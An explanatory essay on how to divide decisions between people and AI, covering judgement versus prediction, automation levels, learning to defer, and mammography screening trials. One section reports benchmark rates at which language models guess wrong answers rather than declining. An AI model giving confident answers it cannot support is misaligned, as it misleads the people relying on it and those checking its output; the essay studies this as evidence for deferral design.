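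Choosing data also involves values. If a hospital's records contain few women from one part of the city, a model trained on them will probably serve those women worse. Developers can pay to collect more data, but how much to spend on accuracy for a small group is a question about what matters. The central banks' neglect of housing was a similar choice, even if nobody made it deliberately.

### Cheap evaluation

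Companies now also use AI to check a report against a list of criteria, rank proposals, or say whether a case needs a person's attention. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) calls this evaluation and separates it from prediction. He also separates it from organisational judgement (deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them) and authorisation (deciding whether those grounds are good enough to act on). AI can greatly reduce the work of evaluation without making organisational judgement or authorisation any easier.

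Hill hypothesises that organisations will do much more evaluation when it is cheap, provided they have a use for it and other costs, such as reviewing the results, don't cancel the saving. For example, a firm that used to check 10 percent of its transactions could check them all, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

But more evaluations may add little evidence. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, used as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A manager who sees nine models agree could easily be far too confident in their verdict. And if the criteria are wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every case.

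Hill notes that thresholds can also change who really decides. Suppose a bank's software approves payments with a fraud risk below 5 percent, refuses those above 50 percent, and sends the rest to staff. If an engineer raises the lower limit to 10 percent to save money, staff no longer see payments with a risk between 5 and 10 percent. They now make fewer of the decisions, even though their formal powers haven't changed.

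### When instructions run out

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge, and that working out the value of an outcome isn't a prediction problem. Their reason in 2019 was that, outside simple experiments in closed settings, an AI had no way to work out what people value.

That assumption is much weaker now. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. For example, an agent booking a trip may not have been told whether a refundable ticket is worth an extra $80. It then has to weigh the outcomes itself or ask the traveller. If it weighs them using the traveller's past choices, it is predicting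 what the traveller would prefer, so part of the judgement has become a prediction.

OpenAI sets limits on this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text, which gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user think about that, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a choice the user has already made. The rule is sensible, although OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

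### Who sets the weights?

Defenders of the division can reply that people still set the weights and are responsible for them, even if a machine applies them. OpenAI has an arrangement much like this, as described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. In *Our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI says it does not want models to autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity, because it argues that OpenAI would then end up deciding moral questions for everyone.

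The reply is convincing about who has the authority to decide. A model may correctly predict that most patients similar to a particular woman would accept a biopsy, but if she understands the risk and refuses, her refusal isn't an error for the model to correct.

The view is less convincing about what happens in practice. The Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz points out that they often conflict, and a list of values doesn't set how much of one to give up for another, as the ratio of B to C does. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In those cases, training determines how much weight the model gives each value, and nobody can look up those weights.

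People may also let the machine weigh the considerations because doing it themselves takes time and effort. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows in a theoretical model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. When they do, whoever chose the software's default settings has also decided how much each consideration counts.

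How far people can set the weights depends a lot on the task. A hospital can publish a single ratio for biopsies, and a named doctor can defend it or change it for a patient who disagrees. But an agent that manages someone's email and shopping makes hundreds of small trade-offs, and its owner can't write down a ratio for each one. The owner can cap its spending, make it ask before it deletes anything, and review what it did afterwards, but within those limits the model decides most of the trade-offs.

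## Dividing work by what people and machines each do better

Setting the weights is a small part of the work in most decisions. People or machines also have to gather facts, interpret them, and carry out the choice. The oldest systematic proposal for dividing this work is to give each task to whichever does it better.

### Air traffic control in 1951

The best-known comparison comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan that ten psychologists wrote for a US government board. They listed six things that people did better than machines and five that machines did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) pointed out that computers had begun to make several entries out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026)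 collects more recent comparisons.

| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | Ahead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light and sound | People | Depends on the sensor more than on AI |
| Recognising patterns | People | Often machines, which by 2009 beat people at face recognition and lip-reading in some conditions |
| Improvising | People | Machines in some research, people in everyday physical work |
| Storing a lot and recalling what is relevant | People | Machines for general knowledge, starting with IBM's Watson around 2010 |
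| Reasoning from examples to a rule | People | Machines if there is plenty of data, people if there is little |
| Judgement | People | Depends on the task |
| Fast, strong, precise movement | Machines | Machines |
| Repetitive work | Machines | Machines |
| Holding information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Machines |
| Deduction and calculation | Machines | Machines |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Machines |

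In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could infer a general rule from examples. By 2011, as de Winter and Dodou note, machine learning did this routinely. But people still need far less data. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, and developers train language models on at least a thousand times as many.

Fitts and his colleagues used "judgement" to mean drawing on similar past cases to handle a new one, as an experienced controller does in an emergency. Diagnosing unusual patients is a fair test of this ability. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Nori and colleagues in which an AI system solved 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. But the doctors were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, so the gap would be smaller in a real clinic.

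The psychologists also believed that a machine would only ever try the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. This described the machines of 1951 well, but it doesn't fit the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. Robots, however, succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index. In an ordinary kitchen, it now makes more sense to leave the physical work to people and give machines the reasoning, the reverse of what seemed natural in 1951.

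The list's claims about machines are still largely accurate, although they describe calculators and autopilots better than chatbots. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, or make a mistake in a long calculation that a simple program would get right.

Fitts and his colleagues warned that they couldn't foresee what machines engineers would build. They were more confident about people, and that part of their work has held up better. People become bored and inattentive when they watch equipment that rarely needs them, and an air traffic controller can't take over in an emergency without already knowing where the aircraft are. The psychologists therefore concluded that, in general, machines should monitor people. For example, equipment should stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way. People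 kept the trains moving, and automatic equipment guarded against collisions. Many current plans for AI do the reverse and have a person monitor the machine.

### A sepsis alarm in four stages

The 1951 plan described four overall degrees of automation, from a fully automatic system to one in which people keep control and machines give them better information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate some stages of a system a lot and others a little or not at all.

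The choosing stage has a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its mistakes.

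A hospital might, for example, have an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Sepsis can kill quickly, so doctors want to treat it early.

Acquiring information is mostly automatic. The software reads heart rates, temperatures and laboratory results from the patient's record, but a nurse has to take some of the measurements and a doctor has to order some of the tests. If nobody orders a test, the software runs without that result.

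Analysis is fully automatic because the software turns the data into a risk score without help. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 40 of them and for 120 of the others, only one alarm in four is correct.

The hospital has the most freedom at the choosing stage. If the software only alerts staff, they have to examine 160 patients, 120 of them needlessly. If it orders antibiotics by itself, no patient waits for a busy doctor, but 120 people get treatment for a condition they don't have. A compromise at level 6 might place the order unless a doctor cancels it within 15 minutes. The doctor would have time to look at the patient on a quiet afternoon, but on a busy night the 15 minutes would often run out first, and the hospital would in effect have a fully automatic system it never decided to adopt.

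Acting stays almost entirely manual, since a nurse draws the blood and gives the drug. None of these arrangements helps the 10 patients whose sepsis the alarm missed unless someone notices that they are ill.

The model is useful because it replaces the question "should we automate this?" with four smaller ones. But real work doesn't always follow the stages in order. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may order a test whose result sets off the software's alarm, so the alarm partly reflects her own suspicion. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face.

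### Complementary or comparable?

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted every fact in lists like the one from 1951 but rejected the method. As De Winter and Dodou explain his argument, an engineer can compare a person with a machine only by describing the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once the work is described that way, engineers can generally build a machine that does it better, so the comparison always ends by removing the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary instead, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

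Fitts himself came to share some of these doubts. In 1962 he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Jordan's description of machines is out of date. Engineers also no longer need an exact description of a task before a machine can take it over. Mammogram software learned from examples what radiologists struggle to put into words.

His point about complementarity is stronger. A radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall may still be worth having if she catches tumours that it misses. A list of who is better at what can't show this, because her value depends on whether she and the software make the same mistakes.

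### The work that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator stood by. She noticed that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them every task the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, some of them very hard.

Taking over in an emergency is the hardest task. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite being out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same operator may overcorrect and send the process swinging above and below its target. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Those who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive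 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a more basic reason. If the hospital or factory installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking them.

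Her suggestions included letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, giving them practice on simulators, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, she recommended doing it automatically. She was therefore objecting to relying on an unpractised person as the backup, not to automation in general.

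The sepsis alarm could have the same effect on doctors. If it reliably caught the typical cases, doctors would diagnose fewer of them unaided and so have less practice to draw on when recognising unusual ones. The medical evidence of lost skill is still disputed.

Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the question of "who does what" because it assumes automation can take over one function without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines", so they would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Once the hospital has its alarm, nurses spend time answering it. Some may check less often on patients whose alarms are silent, and doctors may order extra tests so they can dismiss a warning. A study of the nurses and the software before installation wouldn't have measured these changes.

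*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony to the whole field of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Specialists in the field rely mainly on training, procedures, design and automation, which can add to the problems they are meant to address.

### In defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou, who think critics have judged the list unfairly, treat it as a scientific theory that explains which tasks designers automate, not as instructions for designing a system. The theory is simple and easy to understand, and it applies to many kinds of work. Its central claim is that designers automate a function when the machine does it better and otherwise leave it to a person. More detailed models include workload, trust and changing conditions, but they often apply only to narrow cases and need difficult calculations.

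They also complain that talk of teamwork leaves it unclear what an engineer should automate, which is a fair criticism of Dekker and Woods. Someone designing a sepsis alarm has to decide whether it may order antibiotics, and the sensible aim of "getting along together" doesn't settle that.

They also rightly point out that the 1951 plan anticipated much of what Bainbridge later wrote. It warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand, and that people would struggle to take over when a machine failed. Most people who cite the list seem to have missed these warnings.

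De Winter and Dodou's defence of the list itself is weaker. They concede that not all 11 statements still hold, and rely instead on the rule that whichever is better at a job, person or machine, should do it. But without the 11 statements, the rule doesn't specify who is better at anything, so it predicts very little. In 2011 they could add that people still did the inductive reasoning and improvising in highly automated systems, but that is much less true now.

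### When the AI is better at everything

The rule also seems to imply that people should do nothing once AI is better at every task. Economists would object that the better worker at a task isn't always the one who should do it. Under the principle of comparative advantage, from trade theory, each party should do the tasks that require it to give up the least other valuable work.

Suppose a clinic has one AI system and one doctor, each available for ten hours a day. Assume for now that their work is equally good.

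| | Scans read per hour | Treatment plans written per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Doctor | 10 | 10 |

The clinic needs 100 treatment plans a day and wants to read as many scans as it can. The AI is faster than the doctor at both jobs. If the AI writes the plans, it spends five hours on them and reads 500 scans in the other five. The doctor reads 100 scans that day, for a total of 600. If the doctor writes the plans instead, the AI can read scans all day, and the total is 1,000.

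The clinic gains because the AI could read five scans in the time it spends writing one plan, while the doctor could read only one. The AI's lead over the doctor is larger in scans than in plans, so its time is worth most on scans.

This works only because the AI's time is scarce. Suppose the clinic can rent a second copy of the AI for $2 an hour. The copy writes all 100 plans in five hours for $10, so a doctor who spends a full day writing them saves the clinic only $10. The doctor is still relatively better at plans than at scans, but nobody will do the job for a dollar an hour. A comparative advantage in a task doesn't guarantee that the task is worth a living wage, and with cheap and plentiful AI it may not be.

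For high-stakes decisions, the argument can fail even when AI is scarce, because people and AI rarely do the work equally well. If the doctor makes a serious mistake in 3 plans out of 100 and the AI in 1, the 400 extra scans come with two more serious mistakes a day. The clinic has to weigh the tumours it would find in those scans against the harm to those two patients. It also has to count the time spent passing cases back and forth, which the table leaves out.

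Fitts and his colleagues saw part of this. They wrote that for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines would probably work best, but they left the economics to others.

### Dividing work while AI keeps changing

One response to fast-changing technology is to redivide the work as each decision unfolds. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, break a decision into elements and assign each one by the kind of reasoning it needs. Machines can take deduction, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, and some induction, finding patterns in data. People keep abduction, forming plausible explanations. The researchers compare this division to a soldier and a horse taking a fragile pot to another kingdom. The soldier holds the pot while crossing a slippery river, and the horse carries it over rocky ground.

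The proposal moves tasks around but keeps the strengths of people and machines fixed, so it is a Fitts list with three entries. It is already becoming dated, because one of its main examples of abduction is medical diagnosis, and Nori and colleagues' system outscored doctors at diagnosis the following year. Konsynski and colleagues also say that people should hand over control only once their trust in the technology passes some threshold. That will help only if their trust roughly matches how reliable the technology is.

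Margondai and colleagues think people still have real advantages, though these have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. They assign people to roles rather than to kinds of reasoning. People would specify what they want, handle exceptions, check results and answer for them, and organisations would openly automate the rest. They also distinguish two meanings of "judgement" that are often confused. Using AI needn't weaken the first, knowing what to want, but the second, being able to tell whether a result is good, probably fades without practice. They therefore recommend regular unassisted work in any skill a person needs to keep, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

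They would also have organisations plant known errors in AI output and count how many the checkers catch. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because it tests whether a person can still do the job. Regulators could then require the person and the software together to catch a minimum share of errors, rather than only requiring someone to be present. The weakest part is having people handle exceptions, which leaves them with the hard cases the machine can't handle, as Bainbridge warned. Whether this division produces better decisions than the AI alone depends a good deal on whether the person or the AI is stronger.

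Any such division is temporary because AI is improving quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also cite an analysis by Ord, in which tasks have to be about a quarter as long for AI to succeed 80 percent of the time. If both lengths keep doubling at the same rate, AI will reach 80 percent reliability on a given length of task two doublings, or about 14 months, after it reaches 50 percent. A hospital that hands over a task as soon as AI can do it half the time would therefore be more than a year too early to get 80 percent reliability, which is still far too low for most medical decisions.

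Margondai and colleagues describe their paper as a snapshot that will go out of date, and some of their evidence was already getting old when they wrote the paper. For example, they cite a comparison from the 2025 AI Index in which people outscored AI two to one on research tasks when both had 32 hours. They don't say how often an organisation should revise its division of work.

A hospital could make its own rule to keep a collection of past cases with known outcomes and test every new version of the software on them before changing anyone's job. It could also set a date when each arrangement ends unless someone renews it. But if tasks move every few months, staff have to learn new routines each time. And if an update makes the software worse at a task, the hospital can give that task back to people only if they have kept in practice.

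## Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

A hospital can let software decide some cases and send the rest to a doctor, which computer scientists call deferral. Because the software does the sorting, deferral works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and predict whether a doctor would do better on them.

### Chow's rule

The idea is older than most AI. In 1957 C.K. Chow published a paper on character recognition, in which a machine identifies letters and digits, and a second paper in 1970 worked out the trade-off between making errors and refusing to answer. Chow's rule puts a fixed cost c on refusing a case, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore refuse when

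1 − p > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers the case where c is 0.2. On a yes-or-no question, the machine answers yes if the chance of yes is above 80 percent, no if it is below 20 percent, and refuses to answer in between. The machine doesn't need an exact probability, because 88 percent and 96 percent both lead to yes.

In medicine the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the software refuses to answer whenever the expected loss of its answer is at least c, the loss from refusing. Suppose that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and that having a radiologist look at a scan is 0.3 times as bad as a needless recall. If a needless recall counts as a loss of 1 and the chance of cancer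 is p, clearing the woman has an expected loss of 50p and recalling her has an expected loss of 1 − p. The software should clear her if p is below 0.6 percent, recall her if p is above 70 percent, and otherwise pass the scan to the radiologist. A scan with a 5 percent chance of cancer should therefore go to the radiologist, even though the woman is probably healthy.

Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. The rule also treats every refusal as equally bad, as if the doctor who receives the refused cases were equally good at all of them.

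### Taking the doctor's mistakes into account

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that second assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the software's uncertain answer. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness very well, the software should pass those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

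The same reasoning applies to bail. If software is unsure about defendants from some group and the judge is biased against that group, passing those cases to the judge may make the decisions less fair as well as less accurate. Madras and colleagues also prove that their method reduces to the older one if the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

The rule for a case x is that the AI decides if

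L_AI(x) < L_person(x) + k

L_AI(x) and L_person(x) are the expected losses from the AI's and the person's mistakes on cases like x, and k is the cost of the person's time. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that a rule of this kind minimises the number of mistakes when k is zero and all mistakes are equally bad. The paper also allows for an added cost each time the system consults the expert.

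Mozannar and Sontag show that when an AI is too simple to learn everything, it can be a mistake to train it first and then divide cases by comparing estimates of how often it and the expert are right. Suppose there are two kinds of scan, and the radiologist already reads one kind perfectly. An AI trained alone has to compromise between the two kinds and may end up bad at both. If developers train it together with the rule for passing cases on, it can concentrate on the scans the radiologist finds difficult.

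The method adds "pass this to the expert" to the software's possible answers. During training, the software receives a reward for giving the correct diagnosis or for passing on a case that the expert got right. This requires the expert's past decisions and the correct diagnoses. A hospital may have the decisions, but it often learns the correct diagnoses late or never.

Later work covers more realistic choices. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with several experts who have different costs. A system could, for example, send an ordinary case to a junior doctor and an unusual one to a specialist. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites research on limiting each expert's workload and on learning from records that are missing some of the experts' answers.

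### A thousand cases

A made-up example shows how much there is to gain. A clinic has 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The AI is right on 98 percent of the easy cases and 70 percent of the hard ones. The doctor is right on 92 percent of the easy cases and 85 percent of the hard ones.

| Who decides | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 736 | 170 | 906 (90.6%) |
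| AI alone | 784 | 140 | 924 (92.4%) |
| AI takes all the easy cases, doctor all the hard ones | 784 | 170 | 954 (95.4%) |
| AI passes on 100 hard cases and, by mistake, 100 easy ones | 778 | 155 | 933 (93.3%) |

Perfect sorting prevents 30 of the 76 mistakes that the AI would make alone. With the imperfect sorting in the last row, the doctor sees the same number of cases, but the clinic prevents only 9.

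Passing on a hard case prevents 0.15 mistakes on average, and passing on an easy one adds 0.06. Passing cases on therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 29 percent of them are hard (0.06 / 0.21). If the AI picked 200 cases at random, only 20 percent would be hard, and the clinic would do slightly worse than with the AI alone.

Whether to send cases to the doctor also depends on the cost of the doctor's time. Suppose a mistake costs the clinic $1,000 and each case takes $50 of the doctor's time, so 200 cases cost $10,000. Perfect sorting prevents $30,000 worth of mistakes, so it is worth the cost. The imperfect sorting prevents only $9,000 worth, so the clinic would be $1,000 better off letting the AI decide everything. If a mistake costs $100,000, which is more realistic for a missed cancer, even the imperfect sorting is well worth the doctor's time.

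### Sorting scans in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best real test of sorting cases by an AI score. The score only determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so the software never decided a case alone.

This is consistent with Chow's rule, even though the scans that got extra attention were those with the highest risk and not those in the middle. Cancer is rare, so even the riskiest scans are uncertain, and a second opinion is most useful for uncertain scans. If the trial's 44 percent saving in reading work refers to the number of readings, about 12 percent of the scans went to two radiologists. About 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, so even if all of them were in that group, only about 7 percent of the group had cancer.

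The trial's design is strong. It assigned women to the two groups at random, and Gommers and colleagues excluded only 19 of the 105,934 from the analysis. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* notes that no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results at that point.

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers than screening without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The result was less decisive for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer of these cancers with AI to 18 percent more, just inside the trial's limit of 20 percent more.

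The published rates imply that screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without (6.4 compared with 5.0), but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up between rounds. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have shown up at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a tumour one round earlier can still matter a lot, and the AI group had fewer large or advanced cancers between rounds (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

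The trial also didn't test the sorting separately from the software's marks on suspicious spots, which may have produced much of the gain in detection. The saving in work came from the sorting, which removed the second reader. MASAI is good evidence that this sorting, combined with the marks, saves a lot of work without making screening much worse, but it doesn't show whether sorting alone finds more cancer.

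### Germany's larger but weaker study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. The software in PRAIM followed Chow's rule more closely. It tagged scans with very low risk as "normal" and kept an alarm in reserve for those with the highest risk. It gave no assessment of the scans in between.

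The alarm, called a safety net in the study, appeared only after a radiologist had judged a high-risk scan to be unsuspicious. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alarms and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They also recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. But more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues had no results yet on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, and said these results would take two to three years of follow-up.

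The main weakness is that nobody assigned women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and they could often see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer to read all the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore got more of the easy scans, which Eisemann and colleagues call "severe selection bias".

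The researchers abandoned their original analysis and statistically corrected for who read each scan and whether the software had tagged it normal. The correction greatly increased the AI group's estimated advantage in detection rate, which was only about 8 percent without it. An increase makes sense, because a group with more healthy women should have fewer cancers to find. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no false effect, at 0.8 percent, but the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so a moderate bias could remain. Some of the study's co-authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

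PRAIM gives some idea of what would happen if the software decided the easiest cases by itself. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if radiologists had not read the scans tagged normal, screening would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the usual arrangement, almost as many as the AI group found with radiologists reading every scan. It would also have recalled 15 percent fewer women than the usual arrangement.

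The 20 cancers may be an undercount. Radiologists who didn't use the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans tagged normal, almost twice the rate of those who did. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so the difference could be due to chance or selection. It could also mean that radiologists look less carefully at a scan when they see it tagged normal.

### How often chatbots guess

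Mammogram software does one narrow task, and its makers can set the thresholds using past scans. General language models have to identify which questions they can't answer reliably, on almost any subject, and some of them do this badly.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions on subjects including health, law and business. Models can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

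wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. In October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. (Google's models ran at high effort, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's at maximum effort.)

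A rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong, since the rate excludes questions it gets right. A model that knows a lot can guess often and still make few mistakes overall. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the questions right, more than any other model, but its published scores imply a guessing rate of about 57 percent.

The best model for deferral therefore depends on who answers the questions it leaves. The table shows estimated results for 1,000 questions, based on the published scores. The last two columns assume that a person answers every question the model declined or only partly answered, and gets 80 or 50 percent of them right.

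| Model | Right | Wrong | Left for a person | Total right, person at 80% | Total right, person at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 879 | 730 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 879 | 767 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 862 | 835 |

With a good expert, either Gemini model leads to slightly more right answers than Fable 5.2, even though both have much less knowledge. But Argon leaves the expert more than five times as many questions as Fable 5.2 does, for a gain of only 17 right answers. With a weaker expert, Fable 5.2 is clearly better. However, the totals may understate the harm from wrong answers that nobody checks, and Fable 5.2 gives about 120 of those, compared with 21 for Argon.

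These questions test factual recall, so the rates may not carry over to diagnosis or legal advice. How often a model declines to answer also depends partly on its developers and settings. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. A model that guesses too often may still produce useful confidence estimates, which a separate program could use to decide which cases to pass on. But a hospital can't assume that a model that gets more answers right is also better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

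### Cases unlike the training data

A deferral rule is most likely to fail on cases unlike any the software was trained on. Mozannar and Sontag assume that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a new disease breaks that assumption. The software still produces a score for each scan, but that score may not fall in the uncertain range.

Suppose a new scanner affects 100 of the clinic's 800 easy cases. The AI now gets only 60 percent of those right but still scores them as easy, while the doctor would still get 92 percent right. If all the other cases are sorted perfectly, the total number of correct answers falls from 954 to 916. The AI still refers the same 200 cases to the doctor, so a manager who watches only the number of referrals wouldn't notice the problem.

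Google's mammogram software had a problem of this kind in Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, where it caught 54.1 percent of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7 percent. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold. Running the software silently first let them find the problem before it could harm anyone.

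Random human checks of the AI's confident cases can reveal changes that come after a silent trial ends. They also show how well the clinic's doctors do on easy cases, which the clinic would stop learning if the AI decided all of them. The rule needs that information to compare the doctors with the AI. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of recent work on rules that keep learning as the available experts change, but such rules still need someone to find out the correct answers.

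### Doctors who see only hard cases

The rule also works only if the doctor stays as accurate after the AI has taken the easy cases. Madras and colleagues describe the person in their system as "a fixed, unknown black-box". They found that deferral could make the system fairer, more accurate or both, even when some decision-makers were biased or inconsistent, but their decision-makers were simulated and couldn't get tired or out of practice. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts and image labels from people whose workload didn't depend on the software.

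Seeing fewer easy cases could give a real doctor less sense of what normal looks like and less rest between difficult decisions. A doctor who knows that the software passed a case on may also expect to find something wrong. But a radiologist who sees more cancers might stay more alert than one who looks at hundreds of healthy scans in a row. The overall effect could be good or bad, so it needs measuring.

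In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans the software tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The software tagged 59 percent of scans in the AI group as normal, but taking these out of the radiologists' workload would save only about 46 percent of the reading time. If a clinic cut its radiologists by 59 percent, those left would have to rush the hardest scans.

In the example of 1,000 cases, the doctor gets 85 percent of the hard cases right when they come mixed with easy ones. If that falls to 75 percent when the doctor sees only hard cases, the total number of correct answers drops from 954 to 934. At 70 percent, the result is no better than if the AI handled every case alone, and below that it is worse. A clinic that measured the doctor's accuracy only before introducing the software would still expect 954.

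One remedy is to keep giving the doctor some easy cases. In the example, adding 100 of them causes about 6 extra mistakes, because the AI is better at those. Leaving aside the doctor's extra time, this is worthwhile if the mix raises the doctor's accuracy on the 200 hard cases by more than 3 percentage points. The clinic can test this by trying different mixes and checking the doctor's answers against later diagnoses. It should then base the rule on the doctor's accuracy with the new mix, and measure that accuracy again whenever the mix changes.

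## Letting the more accurate party decide alone

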